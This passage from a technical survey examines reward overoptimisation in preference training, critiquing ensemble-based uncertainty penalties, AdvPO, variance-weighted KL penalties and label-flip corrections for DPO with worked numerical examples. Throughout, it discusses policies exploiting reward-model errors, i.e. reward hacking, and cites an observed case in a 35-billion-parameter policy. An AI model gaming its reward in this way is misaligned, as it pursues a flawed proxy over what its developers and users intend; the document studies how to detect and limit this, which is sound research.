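The guarantee requires an enormous $\beta$. For a 5% chance of failure, $\beta$ must be about $\sqrt{3N}$. With a single prompt and responses of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, $N$ is about $10^{94}$ and $\beta$ is about $10^{47}$. If both scores had a standard deviation of 1, moving ten percentage points of probability from one response to another would incur a penalty of around $10^{46}$, so the policy could not make such a change.

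A $\beta$ of 1.64 would be enough for one policy chosen in advance. It has to be larger to cover every policy that the scores might lead training to choose. Assuming more structure in the reward would allow a smaller $\beta$. If the reward were a weighted sum of 4,096 features, as in the linear head described earlier, the same argument would give a $\beta$ of about 111, because the errors could vary in only 4,096 directions.

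The other theorem concerns the form that Banerjee and Gopalan use in training, a KL penalty weighted by variance. The policy maximises the estimated reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[\sigma^2(x,y)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

The printed solution is $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\!\big(\hat R/(\beta\sigma^2)\big)$, where $\beta$ is now the multiplier on the constraint. The proof derives this by dividing the expression inside the expectation by $\sigma^2$, which is valid only when $\sigma^2$ is the same for every response. Otherwise, the division changes the relative weight of each response.

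To find the true optimum for one prompt, add a multiplier $c$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero:

$$\hat R - \beta\sigma^2\Big(\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+1\Big) - c = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R - c}{\beta\sigma^2}-1\right).$$

In the ordinary case, $c$ cancels in the normalisation because it affects every response equally, but here it is divided by each response's own variance, so it must stay in the exponent.

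The difference affects how often each response is picked. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives two responses equally often. Their scores are equal, but their variances are 1 and 4. The table shows how often each formula picks the response with the smaller variance.

| Formula | Both scores 2 | Both scores −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed solution | 82% | 18% |
| Exact optimum | 74% | 74% |
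| Weighted term treated as part of the reward | 50% | 50% |

The printed solution prefers the reliable response when both responses score 2 and the unreliable one when both score −2, although only differences between scores are meaningful under the Bradley–Terry model. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the exact optimum, because $c$ absorbs the shift.

The exact optimum moves away from the reference policy even though both responses have the same score. At the reference policy, the derivative of the objective is the variance-penalised reward $\hat R - \beta\sigma^2$ (with $\lambda = \beta$) plus a constant. The weighted KL term therefore acts partly as a variance penalty on the reward.

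The result depends on the implementation. Banerjee and Gopalan subtract a weighted log-ratio from the reward that the reinforcement-learning algorithm receives, using $\sigma$ where the theorem has $\sigma^2$. The algorithm treats the resulting reward as fixed when it computes each update, which removes the $-1$ from the exponent. When the scores are equal, the policy stays where it started, as in the last row of the table.

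### What the results assume

All of these results assume the variances are known. In practice a developer has to estimate them, and optimisation can exploit errors in these estimates as well as errors in the scores. With a four-member ensemble and normally distributed scores, about four of every 100 candidate responses get an estimated variance below a tenth of the true one. These responses look far more reliable than they are, and a rule that favours low variance will tend to choose them.

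Banerjee and colleagues also assume that errors on different responses are independent, which is doubtful for the errors that matter most. Suppose training raises the probability of 100 long responses by half a percentage point each, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, their contribution to the estimated improvement has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the only error is that the reward model overrates or underrates length, it is the same for all 100 responses, and the standard deviation is 0.5, ten times as large.

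The most important assumption is that errors are centred on zero. The entropic formula likewise assumes that the ensemble's scores are spread around the true reward. The adversary can reweight those scores, but it can't introduce a score that no member gave. If all four members give a bad response 5 points, the mean, the worst case, the variance penalty and the exact formula all give it 5 points.

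Weighting by variance can increase the risk when a reward estimate is wrong but has low variance. Suppose the true rewards are again 1, 1.5 and 2, but the reward model overrates the worst option by 3 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The other two estimates are unbiased, with standard deviations of 3. By the same calculation as before, the ordinary policy does worse than the reference policy 75% of the time, and the variance-weighted policy does so 83% of the time.

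## Training experiments that penalise uncertain rewards

A penalty on uncertain rewards can help only if reward models are uncertain about the responses that a policy would otherwise exploit. Researchers have tested whether they are by training policies with and without such penalties and comparing the results.

### Using a gold reward model as the judge

Most of these experiments follow Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters. It labels the training data for smaller reward models and scores the policy trained against them. Because gold scores are easy to obtain, researchers can measure quality throughout training and see where it begins to fall.

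The simulation leaves out some of the ways real preference training fails. The gold model is itself a reward model, usually fitted to human preferences between ordinary responses. A policy that has moved far from its starting point produces text unlike those responses, so the gold score is least reliable late in training, when overoptimisation is most likely. The gold score also can't reveal mistakes that the gold model shares with the smaller reward models.

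Human disagreement is also hard to imitate. Researchers usually simulate it by flipping a fixed share of the labels at random, and these flips tend to cancel out over a large dataset. Real annotators disagree about length, detail and formatting, which can push a reward model towards superficial cues. The gold model also provides all its labels before policy training starts, whereas some developers keep collecting labels as the policy changes. Afrin and Shihab treat overoptimisation measured this way as one tractable form of a broader problem.

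Most of the policies described below are also small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The policy in which Baldo and colleagues observed reward hacking in 2026 had 35 billion.

### Moving less or choosing better

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Anything that makes the policy move less can therefore appear to prevent overoptimisation. Under their formula for reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of about 20, and falls to 0.79 by a KL divergence of 100. A penalty that merely slowed the policy so that it finished at 20 instead of 100 would more than double the final score, even if the penalty contained no information about which rewards were wrong.

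A developer can slow a policy without an ensemble by stopping early or raising the KL penalty. An experiment therefore has to compare policies at the same KL divergence to show that the uncertainty estimates themselves are useful. The policy's gold scores will lie on the same curve as those of ordinary training if the uncertainty penalty only slows it, and above that curve if the penalty steers it towards better responses. A higher peak in the gold score is therefore better evidence that the estimates help than a later peak.

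Best-of-n sampling provides this comparison automatically. Its KL divergence from the original policy is approximately

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

whatever rule picks the winner. Two scoring rules with the same $n$ have therefore moved the same distance.

### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic study of using reward-model ensembles to limit overoptimisation in language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model fitted to human preferences as the gold model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and in the main experiments they flipped 25% of the labels. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the starting values of their output layers and the order of the training examples.

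With best-of-n, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the members' scores did when the labels were noisy. All three rules raised the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary, so the table gives win rates, which avoid that problem. With 25% label noise, it shows how often the gold model scored each rule's final response higher than one chosen by a single reward model or produced by a policy trained with one.

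| Method and size of reward model | Average of five | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the improvement comes from averaging, and the variance penalty adds between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, averaging helps less and the penalty adds 7 or 8 points, though win rates vary by 3 or 4 points depending on which single model is the opponent. The penalty therefore contributed most in the experiments where the policy's distance from its starting model was free to vary, as one would expect if part of its benefit came from slowing the policy's movement away from that model.

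Other results suggest that slowing down is not the whole explanation. The reinforcement-learning runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the researchers needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and this considerably lowered the final gold score. The two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation without a KL penalty, but needed a coefficient of 0.01 to eliminate it, which barely lowered performance. When each method used the KL coefficient that produced its best final gold score, the variance-penalised policy still beat single-model policies 63% of the time with 44-million-parameter reward models.

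That is a reasonably strong baseline, but the researchers compared policies at the end of training, and a single-model policy saved at its peak would have been harder to beat. They also used the gold score to choose the KL coefficients. A developer would have to pay for human evaluations of each run to do the same.

During training with noisy labels, the variance among the five members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their average, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This confirms that the penalty limited the variance as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the rewards were accurate, because a policy can also keep the variance low by producing responses that all five members score too highly.

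Ordinary validation did not show which reward models were vulnerable to overoptimisation. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, but others were.

The sample responses also show flaws that a gold score can miss. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating the same few claims about a "major hub". The variance-penalised policy wrote a more varied answer, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

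### Cheaper ensembles

Five complete reward models take a lot of memory during reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with five low-rank adapters on one model. Ordinary training made the adapters too similar, so the researchers added a term to the training objective that favours differences between their weights.

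The term stacks the adapters' weight matrices into one matrix $A$ and increases

$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the matrix's singular values and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose each of two adapters had a single row of weights with length 1. If the rows were identical, the ratio would be 1. If they were at right angles, it would be about 1.41.

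Adapters with different weights can still make the same mistakes. Another problem is that the preference loss applies to the average of the five scores, so no single adapter has to fit the data. One adapter could score a response 3 points too high and another 3 points too low without affecting the loss. Their disagreement would then partly reflect how training happened to divide the reward between them, and more data might not change that.

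Zhai and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, the reward model 350 million and the gold model 6 billion. For dialogue, the policy and reward model each had 7 billion parameters. The gold model for dialogue had only 3 billion, but they chose it because it had been trained on more preference data. People labelled the dialogue data, so the gold model served as an independent check rather than the source of the reward.

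Disagreement within the ensemble kept rising gradually when the diversity term was included, but without it, disagreement rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50 and then no longer distinguished good responses from overoptimised ones. When the policy maximised the diverse ensemble's average score, the gold score still rose and then fell. Penalising uncertainty by subtracting the standard deviation from that average removed the fall in the summarisation task, over four random seeds. This comparison is useful because the ensemble was the same with and without the penalty.

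The researchers also report that their method reached a higher gold score than ordinary training at a smaller KL divergence. Stopping an ordinary run before its gold score began to fall could produce the same pattern, as the numerical example above shows. The two methods handled the KL penalty differently. Ordinary training included it in the reward, while the new method applied a squared version of it directly to the policy. So the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the uncertainty penalty. Zhai and colleagues note that the uncertainty penalty may discourage good but unfamiliar responses.

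An ensemble of output heads takes even less computation. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three linear heads to one 1.3-billion-parameter model and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They compared this with three complete reward models and with a single one, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and running three random seeds. With the single model, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall. The three heads did better than the single model and about as well as the three complete models, with one pass through the preference data instead of three.

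Ahmed and colleagues rightly plotted the gold score against KL divergence, but their main experiment had no run that averaged the heads, so it can't separate the effect of taking the pessimistic minimum from the effect of having several heads. Their choice of three ensemble members also rests on a misreading of Coste and colleagues, whom they cite as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth. That study reports a noticeable gap between three and four members and little difference between four and five.

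### AdvPO

The rules tested so far penalise each response separately. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) propose AdvPO in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. AdvPO instead looks for the single error in the reward model that would most damage the policy as a whole.

As in the Bayesian linear head described earlier, the reward is a weighted sum of the reward model's final embedding, $\theta^\top z$. AdvPO considers every set of weights within a certain distance of the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, and assumes the one that makes the policy look worst. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's worst-case advantage over the reference responses is

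$$\hat\theta^\top g - b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g},$$

where $M$ summarises the embeddings in the preference data and $b$ sets the size of the region. The policy maximises this quantity, minus the usual KL penalty.

Suppose $M$ is the identity matrix, $b = 1$ and the average reference embedding is $(0,0)$. The policy gives two responses equally often, with embeddings $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. A penalty on each response would subtract 2 from both rewards. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because any error in the second weight that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount. If both responses had the embedding $(0,2)$, AdvPO would also subtract 2. Its penalty is therefore small when errors cancel across responses and larger when the whole policy shifts in one direction, for example towards longer answers. This suits preference training better than the assumption in some of the theory that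 errors are independent.

The matrix $M$ has a flaw, however. It adds up the embeddings of the individual responses,

$$M = \lambda I + \sum \big(z_w z_w^\top + z_l z_l^\top\big),$$

whereas a comparison is informative only about features on which its two responses differ. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and all 99 comparisons are between responses with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. They contain no information about how the second feature affects the reward. For a new response with embedding $(0,3)$, the difference-based formula from the Bayesian head gives an uncertainty of 3, the same as before any data. AdvPO's matrix gives about 0.3 when $b = 1$, and the figure keeps shrinking as such comparisons accumulate. The theorem behind AdvPO therefore can't hold for comparisons with a fixed $b$. In practice, the researchers tune $b$, trying four values, so the experiments don't depend on the theorem.

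Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO's uncertainty estimate on responses from a policy during optimisation, which held-out tests usually omit. They used 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models with 13-billion-parameter gold models, and turned off the KL penalty to make overoptimisation as severe as possible. The estimate rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries, and using five models didn't help. But almost anything that grows during training, including response length or the KL divergence itself, would correlate with that gap. A more demanding test would compare responses from the same point in training.

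In the same simulation, AdvPO kept a high gold score and a small KL divergence from the initial policy, while ordinary PPO moved further from that policy and its gold score fell. Again, a policy that changed more slowly would produce the same result.

For the final evaluation, the researchers trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or were ties. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses, leaving out ties.

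| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 62–40 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 71–50 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 73–61 | 74–17 |
| Three-member ensemble with a variance penalty | 86–61 | 77–20 |

On summaries, most of AdvPO's advantage seems to come from the reference responses, since it beat a version of itself without them by about as much as it beat ordinary PPO. The second row comes closest to isolating the effect of penalising uncertainty, because both policies used reference responses. Neither result in that row is conclusive alone, but the combined score was 126 to 89. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only a little over 1% of the time.

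That comparison also favours AdvPO because the researchers chose the final policies differently. For PPO, they kept the version with the highest reward-model score on validation prompts, while for AdvPO they kept one with a high score whose uncertainty was not continually rising. Choosing by reward alone tends to pick a version that has already exploited the reward model, whereas the AdvPO rule is a form of early stopping. The researchers gave both methods the same KL coefficient, 0.05, but did not match how far the policies moved. Choosing the PPO policy by the AdvPO rule would have made the comparison fairer.

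### A penalty based on overlap

Hahami and colleagues argue that a reward model should output a whole distribution of possible rewards. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, built one that gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, then trained a policy with a penalty on uncertainty. They do not use the standard deviation itself as the penalty. Instead, they measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses:

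$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\;e^{-d^2/(4v)},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two standard deviations, $v$ is the sum of their squares and $d$ is the gap between the two means. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely touch. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with the responses that the policy has generated most recently.

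This measure has an awkward property. Suppose the recent responses all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare four new ones.

| New response | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.00 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 0.62 |
| Mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 0.14 |
| Mean 4, standard deviation 5 | 0.53 |

The typical response gets the highest uncertainty, and one with an exceptionally high score gets the lowest. If the reward model greatly overrates a response and gives it an ordinary standard deviation, the penalty makes that response more attractive relative to the others. The penalty therefore favours an exploit when the policy first discovers it. This advantage fades once the policy writes many such responses, because they then overlap with one another.

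The measure did well in tests on whole datasets. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the measure rose until half were reversed and then fell, as a measure of data noise should. It was also higher for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary English chat. The disagreement among five separate reward models showed neither pattern. However, a measure can be informative when averaged over a dataset and still rank individual responses badly.

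In reinforcement learning, the win rate of a policy trained against an ordinary Bradley–Terry model peaked at around step 600 and then declined. With the new reward model and penalty, the policy kept improving for longer and reached a higher maximum. The later peak could mean only that the policy moved less per step. The higher maximum is better evidence of a benefit, but the penalty may not have caused it. Even without the penalty, the new model was slightly more accurate, scoring 84.2% on RewardBench against 82.9% for the Bradley–Terry model.

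### Eighty policies per condition

Banerjee and colleagues asked how often training makes a policy worse than it was before. In each of seven conditions, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a KL penalty weighted by the variance of the reward. In one condition, the policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the reward was the average of the ten output heads described at the beginning of the report. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. In the other six, a Gemini or DeepSeek model gave the reward for responses from Mistral-7B or the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

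The average true reward was statistically the same for both methods in every condition, but it varied less between the variance-weighted policies. The table shows the share of policies that did worse than the reference policy. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven differences are significant in a one-sided two-proportion test. The last column gives the results of the same test with 80 policies per method.

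| Policy and source of reward | Ordinary | Variance-weighted | Reported p-value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten heads | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Mistral, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.028 | 0.19 |
| Mistral, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.000003 | 0.000004 |
| Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Qwen, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.038 | 0.24 |
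| Qwen, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.042 | 0.24 |

Four of the seven differences are too large to be due to chance, including those for GPT-2 and for Mistral with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three could be due to chance.

The gains from training were small, however. For Mistral with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two methods averaged 33.09 and 33.06 on a scale from 1 to 100. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the risks in the table imply that the reference policy scored about 32.9. Ordinary training therefore improved the average by about 0.2 points, and a gain or loss of that size would matter little to a user. The standard deviation between runs was 0.4, and ordinary training often produced a policy that scored below the reference policy. Variance weighting cut the standard deviation to 0.14.

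### Uncertainty that is correct by construction

The six conditions with Mistral and Qwen cannot test whether a developer's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The researchers asked the Gemini or DeepSeek model for a range of scores that a diverse population might give a text for its aesthetic value. They drew the training reward at random from that range, calculated its variance from the range's width, and defined the true reward as the midpoint. If the range was 30 to 50, the reward was a random number within it, the variance was $20^2/12 \approx 33$, and the true reward was 40.

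The reward is therefore correct on average for every response, and its variance is known exactly. No response is consistently overrated, so there is no false reward for the policy to exploit. The only problem is noise that the researchers added, which they could have removed by training on the midpoint of the range. The width of the range also represents disagreement among readers, which is data noise, so the experiment doesn't test estimation uncertainty.

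The Qwen results are also odd because the listed learning rate is $3.14 \times 10^{-9}$, about 18,000 times smaller than the one for Mistral. Unless that is a misprint, the Qwen policies can hardly have changed during training, so the choice of penalty is unlikely to have affected them.

The GPT-2 condition is the most informative, because the variances came from real reward-model outputs and a different model judged the results. But the researchers trained only one set of ten heads and used its average score in all 80 runs. In their theory, a policy risks doing worse because the reward model might have come out differently. Here the reward model's errors were the same in every run, and only the randomness in generating responses and training the policy varied. The result shows that variance weighting made training more repeatable, but testing the theory's claim would require retraining the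 reward model for each policy.

### Did the policies move the same distance?

Multiplying the KL penalty by a variance changes both its average strength and how it varies across responses. If the variances average 4, the penalty is four times as strong overall, and an ordinary penalty with a coefficient four times as large might work just as well.

For GPT-2, Banerjee and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.2 for ordinary training and 0.05 for the variance-weighted version, aiming to keep the KL divergences similar. The two penalties are equally strong for a response with a variance of 4. Variances on benchmark responses ranged from about 3 to 14, giving effective coefficients between 0.15 and 0.7. The weighted penalty may therefore have been somewhat stronger on average, though GPT-2's own responses could have had different variances. The researchers do not report how far the policies actually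 moved.

A shorter distance from the reference policy probably doesn't explain the GPT-2 result by itself. For small changes to a policy, halving the distance halves both the average gain and the spread between runs, so the chance of doing worse stays the same. This is why the formulas in the theory don't depend on the size of the limit. In the experiment, the average gain over the reference policy was about 0.15 with ordinary training and 0.18 with variance weighting, while the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.11. A uniformly stronger penalty would probably have reduced the gain too. However, the ordinary policies may have moved so far that further training added instability without adding reward. In that case, stopping them earlier would also have reduced the spread.

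For Mistral and Qwen, both methods started with the same coefficient, even though a range 40 points wide has a variance of 133. An automatic adjustment then steered the KL divergence towards a target of 0.7. This could have made the two methods comparable, but a shared target doesn't show that they reached it, and the Qwen policies could hardly have done so at the listed learning rate.

Another experiment was meant to show that weighting helps more when the variances differ more. The researchers narrowed the scoring scale for Qwen from 1–100 to 1–10, and the advantage shrank. Ordinary training had produced 4.5 times as much variance between policies as weighted training, but on the narrower scale it produced only 1.8 times as much. However, dividing every score by 10 divides the variances by 100, which also makes the weighted KL penalty about ten times weaker relative to the reward. The advantage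 could have shrunk for that reason alone. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by training a third group of policies with a KL penalty that used the average variance for every response. That penalty would have been about as strong overall, but it would not have depended on which rewards were uncertain.

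## Training directly on preference pairs

The safeguards described so far act on a separate reward model or a separate penalty used with it. DPO has neither, so a developer who wants to allow for uncertainty has to change how each labelled pair updates the policy.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of change. Label corrections account for pairs whose label is wrong or ambiguous. Pessimistic methods account for estimation error, mostly by limiting how much the policy favors responses that the data barely cover.

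### How strongly a pair moves the policy

Let $g$ be the reward gap that the policy implies between the winner and the loser,

$$g = \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l).$$

The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(g)$, whose derivative with respect to $g$ is $-\sigma(-g)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-g)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

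The bracket sets the direction of the update, towards the winner and away from the loser, and $\sigma(-g)$ is the pair's weight. The weight starts at 0.5, when the policy equals the reference policy. It falls to 0.12 when the implied gap $g$ reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 when the gap is −2, where the policy favours the loser.

The pairs that contradict the policy most also change it the most. Houliston, Pace and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that this is harmful when the label is wrong, because a mislabelled pair contradicts a good policy.

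Training can make the gap too large even when the labels are correct. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, so the correct gap is 0.41. If ten labels split 6–4, the loss is lowest at that gap. If the dataset has only one label for the pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. The same happens when three labels all agree, which they would 28% of the time. Raising $\beta$ changes how far the probabilities must move to produce a given gap, but it doesn't help because no finite gap minimises the loss. In practice, early stopping and other pairs that affect the same parameters limit the gap.

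The loss also depends only on the two responses in the pair. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only label says that the first beats the second. DPO reaches its minimum loss whenever the second response has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided. A policy that splits its probability equally between the best and worst responses therefore minimizes the loss, although its average reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy.

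### Assuming a fixed flip rate

The simplest label correction assumes that a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of labels, below one half, is reversed at random. Let $\mathcal L(w,l)$ be the DPO loss with the label as given and $\mathcal L(l,w)$ the loss with the label reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two corrections, conservative DPO (cDPO), which they credit to a 2023 note by Mitchell, and their own robust DPO (rDPO):

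$$\mathcal L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal L(l,w), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The formulas differ mainly in one sign but have nearly opposite effects. The weight on a pair becomes $\sigma(-g)-\varepsilon$ under cDPO and $\sigma(-g)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ under rDPO. With a flip rate of 20%, cDPO stops widening the gap once the policy gives the winner an 80% chance of being preferred, and narrows the gap if it goes further. The rDPO weight never falls below a third, so rDPO keeps widening the gap.

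The larger weight makes sense when each pair has many labels. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and 20% of the labels are flipped, so 74% of the recorded labels favour A. Ordinary DPO settles at 74%, and rDPO recovers the true 90%. cDPO settles at 64%, because it shrinks a preference that the flips had already weakened.

When each pair has only one label, rDPO worsens the problem of the gap growing without limit. Its loss for a single pair has no lower bound, so a wrong label pushes the policy harder than it would under ordinary DPO, and the push never fades. The correction removes the average bias caused by flipped labels but leaves the policy more exposed to estimation error.

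The guarantee for rDPO reflects this need for data. For a policy with $d$ parameters whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the loss in quality by a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

provided that the reference policy's responses cover the feature space well. A flip rate of 40% multiplies the bound by 5, so it takes 25 times as many comparisons to get back to the bound for clean labels. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, which in practice has to be tuned by cross-validation. Chowdhury and colleagues report that rDPO withstood added label noise better than DPO and cDPO did, both in generating film reviews with a given sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

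### Flip rates that vary between pairs

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate flip rate $\varepsilon$ for each pair. Writing $p=\sigma(g)$ for the policy's implied chance that the labelled winner is better, they minimise

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big],$$

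which gives the pair a weight of

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p).$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the ordinary DPO weight. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ it is zero, so the pair has no effect on the policy. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, and training moves the policy towards the response that the annotator rejected. With $p=0.5$, the weight is 0.4 at an estimated flip rate of 10% and −0.4 at 90%.

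The flip rate comes from a logistic regression on the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are under the policy, and their implied rewards. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the right answer if the flip rates are accurate, and that the flip rates converge if the policy's preferences are accurate. Neither result shows that alternating between the updates will correct the flip rates and the policy when both start out wrong.

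In the main experiments, the researchers used a logistic function of the same kinds of features to choose which pairs' labels to reverse. They let their own method use only the length features. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter policy beat its starting point, according to a DeepSeek judge.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% | HH_Golden, 40% |
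|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.0% | 56.4% | 64.4% | 26.9% |
| cDPO | 66.7% | 66.1% | 67.1% | 49.1% |
| rDPO | 65.6% | 54.9% | 57.8% | 54.1% |
| Pair-specific flip rates | 66.9% | 66.9% | 69.8% | 78.6% |

The pair-specific method did best whenever flips were added, and by a very large margin on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the two responses differ widely in quality. Xu and colleagues also found gains with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. But the flips followed a pattern that the method was built to detect. On the original labels, where any mistakes are real ones, the method was no better than DPO on UltraFeedback and within sampling error of it on HH_Golden. On UltraFeedback, rDPO did worse than ordinary DPO at both flip rates, which suggests that a correction can do harm when its assumption about the noise is wrong.

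### Sincere minority preferences

Corrections for flipped labels, like the annotator reliability factors described earlier, can treat differences in taste as errors. If 70% of a pair's many labels favour A, ordinary DPO learns a 70% preference for A. With an assumed flip rate of 30%, both rDPO and the method with pair-specific rates learn that A is always better, because they count the other 30% of labels as mistakes.

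Reversing labels can reinforce a policy's mistakes. Suppose most annotators prefer short answers, except on the few prompts that need a long explanation. A policy that has learned to favour short answers will predict the wrong winner on those prompts. The regression can fit this mismatch by assigning pairs of long responses a flip rate of 70%. Each annotator who chooses the longer explanation then pushes the policy towards the shorter one.

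Xu and colleagues attribute flips to outside factors, such as distraction or deliberate tampering, rather than to what annotators want. That assumption holds for flips a researcher adds, so their experiments can't show how often the method would reverse a sincere choice. Capping the estimated flip rate at 50% would prevent reversals, though the method would still ignore some sincere labels. A developer could also ask new annotators to judge a sample of the pairs marked for reversal. If most of the new annotators repeat the original choice, the label was probably not a mistake.

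### Guarding against a range of probabilities

Instead of estimating a flip rate, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer A, and guard against errors in it. Their method, DPO-PRO, assumes that the true share could lie anywhere in the range

$$q \pm \sqrt{c\,q(1-q)},$$

where the developer chooses $c$. At each step, training uses the value in this range that gives the current policy the highest loss. If the policy favours A, that is the lower end, and if it favours B, the upper end.

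The best policy against this adversary uses whichever value in the range is closest to 50%. With $c=0.1$ and an 80% share for A, the range runs from 67% to 93%, so the policy uses 67%. With a 60% share, the range includes 50%, so the policy learns no preference. Kim and colleagues describe the effect as a penalty on confidence when the preference is weak.

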